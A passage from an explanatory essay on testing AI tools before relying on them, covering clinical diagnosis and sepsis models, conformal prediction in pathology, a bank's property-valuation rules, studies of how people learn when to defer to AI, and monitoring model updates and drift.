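The model's lead over physicians depends partly on who the physicians were and whether they could use reference materials, which raised their accuracy on the hard cases by 14 percentage points. The physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally send such patients to specialists. The gap was smaller in a separate study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%.

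Simulated cases leave much of a doctor's work untested. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, while a frightened patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or lie about drinking. Invented test results may also fit the case more neatly than real ones, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis.

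None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in someone who has none. That matters in a clinic, where a system geared to rare diseases might order a biopsy for a pulled muscle. The simulation also ends with the diagnosis, so it cannot show whether patients recover.

Microsoft's next study, with a hospital in Boston, should fill some of these gaps. EconoTimes reports that real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. If the physicians don't see the system's assessments, this will be close to a silent trial.

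### What clinicians ask for at first

Clinicians want to know more about a new tool than its test score. In *"Hello AI"*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for individual predictions, including the model's general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its "point of view".

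They used "point of view" to mean something like a colleague's standards. Two competent pathologists can grade the same borderline tumour differently because one is stricter, and a doctor who knows this can allow for it when asking for a second opinion. An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model tends to give the higher or the lower grade.

Doctors can learn this by running the model on cases they have already diagnosed, much as the primary care doctors mentioned earlier compared a chest X-ray program with their own readings. To find out whether the pathologist or the model is right when they disagree, the hospital could prepare perhaps 40 old slides with diagnoses that later surgery or a panel of specialists confirmed. Half might be ordinary slides, and the rest might include borderline tumours and slides the model is known to misread. Each pathologist would write down a diagnosis before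 seeing the model's.

### Making a model flag unfamiliar slides

Even a pathologist who knows how a model tends to behave may not notice when an input is unlike the data it was trained on, and most classifiers cannot flag such inputs. A program that sorts lung tumours into two types will assign one of the two to a slide from an eye tumour, possibly with high confidence. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes TRUECAM, a set of additions that lets such programs withhold a classification. The paper covers the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

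TRUECAM first checks whether the slide resembles the training slides. An ordinary network turns each image into a list of numbers, and it can give two very different images nearly the same list. To prevent this, TRUECAM uses a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. One part of it limits how similar the lists for very different images can be, and the other lowers the network's confidence as an image gets further from the training examples. If a slide is too different from the training slides, TRUECAM flags it before attempting a diagnosis.

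The slides that pass are enormous images, which pathology programs cut into small tiles. TRUECAM discards ambiguous tiles, then uses a method called conformal prediction to decide whether to commit to one type. In its simplest form, conformal prediction starts with n known cases and calculates for each

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct type

The tester sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of known slides and α is the share of errors the tester will tolerate. With 99 known slides and α = 5%, that is the 95th score. If that score is 0.70, then for a new slide the program keeps every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it reports only the first type. If they are 60% and 40%, it keeps both, which in effect leaves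 the decision to a pathologist.

The types the program keeps are mathematically guaranteed to include the right one for at least 95% of new slides, on average. But the error rate can be higher than 5% among slides for which the program keeps only one type. If it keeps both types for 30 of 100 slides, it can't be wrong about those, so if there are five errors, all of them are among the other 70, an error rate of about 7%. The guarantee holds only if the new slides come from the same population as the 99 known ones, which is why TRUECAM needs the earlier check for unfamiliar slides.

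To test that check, the researchers collected 631 slides of other cancers, including tumours of the bladder, the eye and the adrenal gland. When they mixed these with an equal number of lung slides, programs with TRUECAM made significantly fewer errors. They averaged the results over 20 separately trained models, so a single lucky training run cannot explain the improvement.

However, tumours from other organs are fairly easy to flag as unfamiliar, and a lung slide from a laboratory that uses a slightly different stain may be harder. A hospital would also see far fewer unfamiliar slides than the test contained, so most flags could be false alarms, as with the sepsis alerts, and pathologists may stop taking them seriously. The hospital should measure both how many unfamiliar slides the program catches and how many ordinary ones it holds back.

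### When the outcome is uncertain, late or changed by treatment

All these tests depend on reference answers, which are often disputable in medicine. No single test defines sepsis, so researchers identify it by applying rules to a patient's record, and different rules produce different sets of patients. In the review of eye-imaging products, 29 of the 131 studies used human performance as their only reference standard. Such studies can show that the software agrees with doctors, but not that it outperforms them.

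Other answers take too long to get. A child's kidney function at age ten is the outcome that matters most to a family, but a hospital cannot run a silent trial for a decade. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the important one. The hospital might use a follow-up scan at six months, and track some of the children for longer to check that the scan predicts their later kidney function.

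The hardest problem is that a model's alerts can prompt treatment that changes the outcomes used to test it. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without extra care. Doctors respond with early antibiotics and prevent 15 of those cases. Because the treatment worked, the records show sepsis in only 25 of the 100 patients, and the alerts seem to have been right 25% of the time instead of 40%. If the vendor then retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that patients like those 15 are safe.

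Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and a model that uses this order as a clue can appear to predict what the doctor already believed. Kamran and colleagues studied this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Epic's first model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. A silent trial would not have prevented this, because doctors order tests whether or not they can see the model's output.

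The most direct solution is to measure whether patients fare better when staff use the model. A randomised trial can do this by giving staff the model's output for some patients and not for others. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found that 70 of 86 such trials reported positive results on their main measure. That is encouraging, although researchers may be less likely to publish trials that fail.

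A hospital could run a small trial by showing staff a random half of the sepsis alerts. Comparing the two halves would show whether the alerts help. The hospital could also use the patients whose alerts were hidden as known cases for testing the model, since the model would not have influenced their care. An ethics committee would have to approve the plan, and the hospital should stop withholding alerts once there is good evidence that they save lives.

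## Turning the findings into rules for use

By this point the bank knows roughly how often the model misprices each kind of house it has tested, and which kinds it has never tested. A loan officer with a customer at the desk needs that record turned into a short written rule for when to use the estimate as it stands, when to check it first, and when to ignore it and call an appraiser, depending on the kind of house.

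### Comparing what each choice costs

The earlier pass mark of 5% assumed only two choices, the model or a $500 appraisal. A staff member can also make a quick check, such as comparing the estimate with three recent sales nearby. Suppose this costs $60 in staff time, catches 80% of bad estimates and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and every rejected estimate goes to the appraiser. A bad estimate that nobody catches still costs $10,000 on average. If p is the model's error rate on a kind of house, the expected cost per house is

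- for relying on the estimate, $10,000 × p
- for checking it, $60 + p × (0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $10,000) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × $500, which comes to $110 + $2,350 × p
- for an appraisal, $500.

Relying on the model is cheapest when the error rate is below about 1.4%, checking is cheapest between about 1.4% and 16.6%, and an appraisal is cheapest above that. As with the pass mark, the bank can use the upper limit on each error rate instead of the measured rate.

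| Kind of house | Bad estimates in test | Upper limit on error rate | Rely | Check | Appraise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, in town | 0 of 300 | 1% | **$100** | $134 | $500 |
| Older, in town | 14 of 380 | about 6% | $600 | **$251** | $500 |
| Farmhouse | 6 of 20 | about 50% | $5,000 | $1,285 | **$500** |

The true error rate for farmhouses might be as low as 15%, which would make checking slightly cheaper than an appraisal, but 20 sales are too few to show that. The water mill has no measured error rate to put into the formula, so it goes to the appraiser.

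The result depends heavily on what share of bad estimates staff catch. If they caught only 30%, checking would be the cheapest choice only for error rates between 3.8% and 5.5%. The bank can measure this share by giving staff a batch of estimates for sold houses, including some known to be bad, and asking them to check the estimates without seeing the sale prices.

The alternative to the model can also be wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) says a person should let the model decide when their own expected loss would be at least as large as the model's. If appraisers badly misprice 2% of houses, the expected cost of an appraisal is $500 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $700. If the only options are the model and an appraiser, the model's break-even error rate then rises from 5% to 7%.

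A game devised by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, shows why the rule should distinguish between kinds of case. Players sorted objects with help from an AI system called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned $0.04 if it was right and lost $0.16 if it was wrong, while working out the answer themselves earned nothing. If q is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

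$0.04 × q − $0.16 × (1 − q) > 0

which means q must be above 80%. Marvin was right exactly 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. A player who knew which objects Marvin got wrong could earn 3.2 cents per object.

### Writing a rule that people can apply

Officers need to know which part of the rule covers a house before they see how the estimate turns out. "Farmhouse" works as a category if the property record has a field for it, but "unusual house" doesn't, because each officer would have to decide what counts. The rule also needs a default for any house it doesn't list, which for this bank is an appraisal.

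Every exception is one more thing to remember. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest two numbers for deciding which weak spots are worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Farmhouses account for 6 of the 20 bad estimates in the table, a coverage of 30%, and their error ratio is 6/14, or 0.43. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, meaning one wrong answer in three, but they say the right cutoff depends on the stakes. Given the bank's costs, the cutoff should be about 0.2, or an error rate of 16.6%. Farmhouses exceed that cutoff, so the rule should include them.

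A list of a model's weak spots may leave out most of its errors. When Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, only one skill passed the cutoff for a weak spot in the language model GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5, five skills passed and accounted for 37.6%. If the bank can't find anything that the 14 badly priced older town houses have in common, officers will have to check every older town house.

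### Teaching people where a model fails

A rule helps only if people follow it well. In the 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether people could learn such rules from well-chosen examples. Participants could either answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let an AI system answer. The researchers divided the questions into 11 topics, such as soccer and politics. They simulated the AI system and made it always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, so they knew exactly what participants ought to learn.

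The study had 150 participants in three groups of 50. One group worked through nine teaching examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the system's answer and two contrasting questions that showed the limits of the lesson, then wrote a rule in their own words. A second group got highlighted words instead of contrasting questions. The third group had no teaching but, unlike the taught groups, could see the system's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it.

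On 15 test questions, scored by how closely the wording of each response matched the correct answer, the taught group averaged 58.2 out of 100 and the untaught group 57.6. Teaching therefore brought no overall gain, though the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the system's answers. Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules, and they averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the system was good at questions about people, when it was good only at those about musicians. Accurate rules may have helped, but careful participants would probably write better rules and score higher anyway.

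In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the rules ready-made. An algorithm searched earlier participants' decisions for groups of cases where people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. New participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule for that group. All participants, including those who weren't taught the rules, also received a card showing the AI's accuracy.

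| Who decided | Spotting traffic lights in blurred photos | Answering exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic-light task, which had 50 people per condition, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant improvement over using the AI without lessons. Showing the relevant rule beside each case did not reliably help, with or without lessons.

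The exam questions probably offered less room for improvement. The AI, GPT-3.5, was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so someone who correctly distrusted its answer often had nothing better to replace it with. A bank with an appraiser is in a better position. The rules may also have been poor. When Stringham and colleagues tested the same method on weak spots they already knew about, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5. Showing GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored close to 4 in several tests.

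Stringham and colleagues then repeated the exam experiment with a different measure. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied rules that did not fit. The study had no control group and used the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice. It also measured whether people could foresee errors, which is necessary but not sufficient for better decisions.

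Information about each case can help even without lessons. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000. People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw the predictions of an AI that was 80% accurate were right 79.0% of the time, and those who were also told its overall accuracy were right 79.6% of the time. Neither gain was significant. People who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction reached 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people reached 81.5%, both significantly better than people without AI.

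The same information misled people when it was wrong. For half of the AI's errors, Behzad and colleagues chose cases where the displayed figure was reassuringly high, and on those cases people followed the AI more often than if they had seen only its prediction. This gives the bank a reason to show officers the error rate for each kind of house, and to define the kinds narrowly enough that the rate is a useful guide to the house being valued.

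Raees and Papangelis reviewed the wider evidence and also found mixed results for attempts to improve how people rely on models. They note that explanations of a model's advice have often led people to rely on it too much. The bank should therefore test any training on its own officers.

### Measuring decisions instead of trust

Recording what officers do is a better way to evaluate training than asking them whether they trust the software more appropriately, though asking is easier. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance only in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It counts how often the person switches to the AI's wrong answers and how often they fail to switch to its right ones.

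Suppose officers judge whether each house is worth enough to cover a loan, then see the model's answer. In 100 cases they disagree with the model, which is right in 70 and wrong in 30. The bank compares two kinds of training:

| | Switched when model was right (of 70) | Switched when model was wrong (of 30) | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| After a general warning | 28 | 12 | 46 |
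| After lessons on weak spots | 56 | 12 | 74 |

Both kinds of training halve over-reliance, and officers might report the same loss of trust after each. But the warning makes officers' decisions worse because it also leads them to reject many more correct answers. The bank can tell which training to keep only by counting how many decisions are right.

Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. The researchers had placed the marks by hand. Some participants corrected the mistakes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections, with a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable. The others only said whether each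 result was right. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, and everybody saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved from round to round. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered mistakes better after fixing them. The experiment did not measure whether the loss of trust changed anyone's decisions, and participants had to make corrections, so people who volunteer them might react differently. Still, the bank should expect staff who routinely correct the software's estimates to underrate it.

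Trust in AI may also be a poor guide to the quality of finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model of employee departures with an AI agent. Those who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result and more satisfied with the AI, but their work did not get significantly better grades. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 made the basic mistake of having it predict a label constructed from the same data it used as input. Behzad and colleagues found the reverse, with decisions differing between groups but answers to questions about trust and understanding not differing.

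### Warnings during use

Some designers try to correct users' trust while they work. For *CRiDiT* (September 2026), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi built a chatbot that continually estimated both its own trustworthiness and the user's trust, and displayed a warning when the two differed too much. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps, while a researcher introduced faults and corrections without their knowledge.

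The estimate of the user's trust did not change after 16 of 25 deliberate faults. When the system judged that someone trusted it too much, it told them to verify the output carefully. The trust estimate stayed the same at 21 of the 26 steps where this warning was used alone. The mismatch was large enough to count as a problem at 103 of the 144 steps, and people may well ignore a warning that appears most of the time.

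Ding and colleagues also chose the wrong starting value. They set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, its score on a general knowledge test, so the system classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked it anything. A score on the user's own kind of task would have been a better starting value.

This was a small, exploratory study, and Ding and colleagues say it was not designed to establish cause and effect. A researcher chose when to intervene and assigned the ratings behind the trustworthiness score, and nobody measured whether participants made better decisions. The results suggest problems to look for in a warning system but cannot show that such warnings fail in general.

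### When an update moves the errors

A rule describes one version of a model, and an update can make the rule wrong even if the new version is better on average. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the game with Marvin. Players had learned, for example, that Marvin was wrong about blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that players had learned to leave to Marvin. The second group did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate version.

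To detect such changes, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In one experiment, researchers trained one classifier to predict loan defaults from 200 examples and a second from 5,000. The second was better at telling defaulters from other borrowers (0.77 compared with 0.72, where 0.5 is guesswork), but its compatibility score was only 0.66, meaning that it got about a third of the cases wrong that the first had got right. Most updates change the training data less drastically, but nothing in ordinary training prevents new errors on cases the old model got right. Developers can add a penalty for such errors, and in these experiments a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

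Suppose the vendor updates the bank's software, and the staff rerun the 700 sales from the first table:

| Kind of house | Officers' rule | Bad estimates, old version | Bad estimates, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, in town | Rely | 0 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Older, in town | Check | 14 of 380 | 3 of 380 |
| Farmhouse | Appraise | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Overall accuracy has risen from 97.1% to 98.0%, but the new errors are on houses that nobody checks. Under the existing rule, uncaught errors on 700 such houses would have cost about $28,000 with the old version, all from older town houses that slipped through the check. With the new version they would cost about $96,000. The compatibility score could still be nearly 99%, so the bank should look at which houses the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, as well as how many.

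### Keeping a fixed set of cases

Rerunning the model on the same sales makes changes easy to see, because differences between the houses cannot explain them. If the update had made no difference to new town houses, there would have been about a 0.4% chance of a split of nine newly wrong and none newly right. The staff should save each version's estimates, exact inputs and settings. They should value each house as of its sale date, or adjust for price changes since then.

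A fixed set gradually becomes less useful, because the vendor may train a later version on those sales and last year's houses may stop resembling this year's applications. The bank should keep the old set to spot changes and add a separate batch of recent sales to measure current accuracy. The random follow-up of open cases described earlier supplies these recent sales as houses sell. The bank can also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks without acting on its results, as hospitals do in silent trials.

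Officers also need to know when the model changes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users when developers modify a model, so that users know when to adjust their expectations. A useful notice would name the affected houses: "From Monday, check estimates for new houses in town."

The model can also become less accurate without an update. To catch this drift early, the bank can compare each month's applications with the houses it used to test the model. This comparison needs no sale prices and would show if, say, many more houses had solar panels. The bank also has to track the model's errors as sale prices arrive, because a general fall in prices would not show up in the applications.

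### Deciding in advance when to stop

The bank should also write down, before anything goes wrong, what will end its reliance on the model. Its limits might be:

| What happens | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new version | Officers check every estimate they would have relied on until staff have rerun the fixed cases |
| At least 4 of a quarter's 100 followed-up estimates for new town houses are bad | Officers check all estimates for new town houses |
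| More than 5% of a month's houses fall outside the tested limits | Officers send those houses to the appraiser, and staff look for sold ones to test |
| The model fails a control case it used to pass | Officers stop using the model until staff find the cause |

The second limit balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true error rate is still 1%, four or more bad estimates in 100 will occur in about 2% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of detecting the rise is about 74% in the first quarter and about 93% within two. A stricter limit would detect problems sooner but interrupt service more often when nothing is wrong.

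Restoring permission should take more evidence than withdrawing it. To show again that the error rate for new town houses is below 1.4%, the bank would need 207 fresh sales with no bad estimates, or about 330 with one bad estimate. Collecting them could take months, but if the model is still performing well, checking these houses in the meantime costs only about $34 more per house than relying on the estimates.
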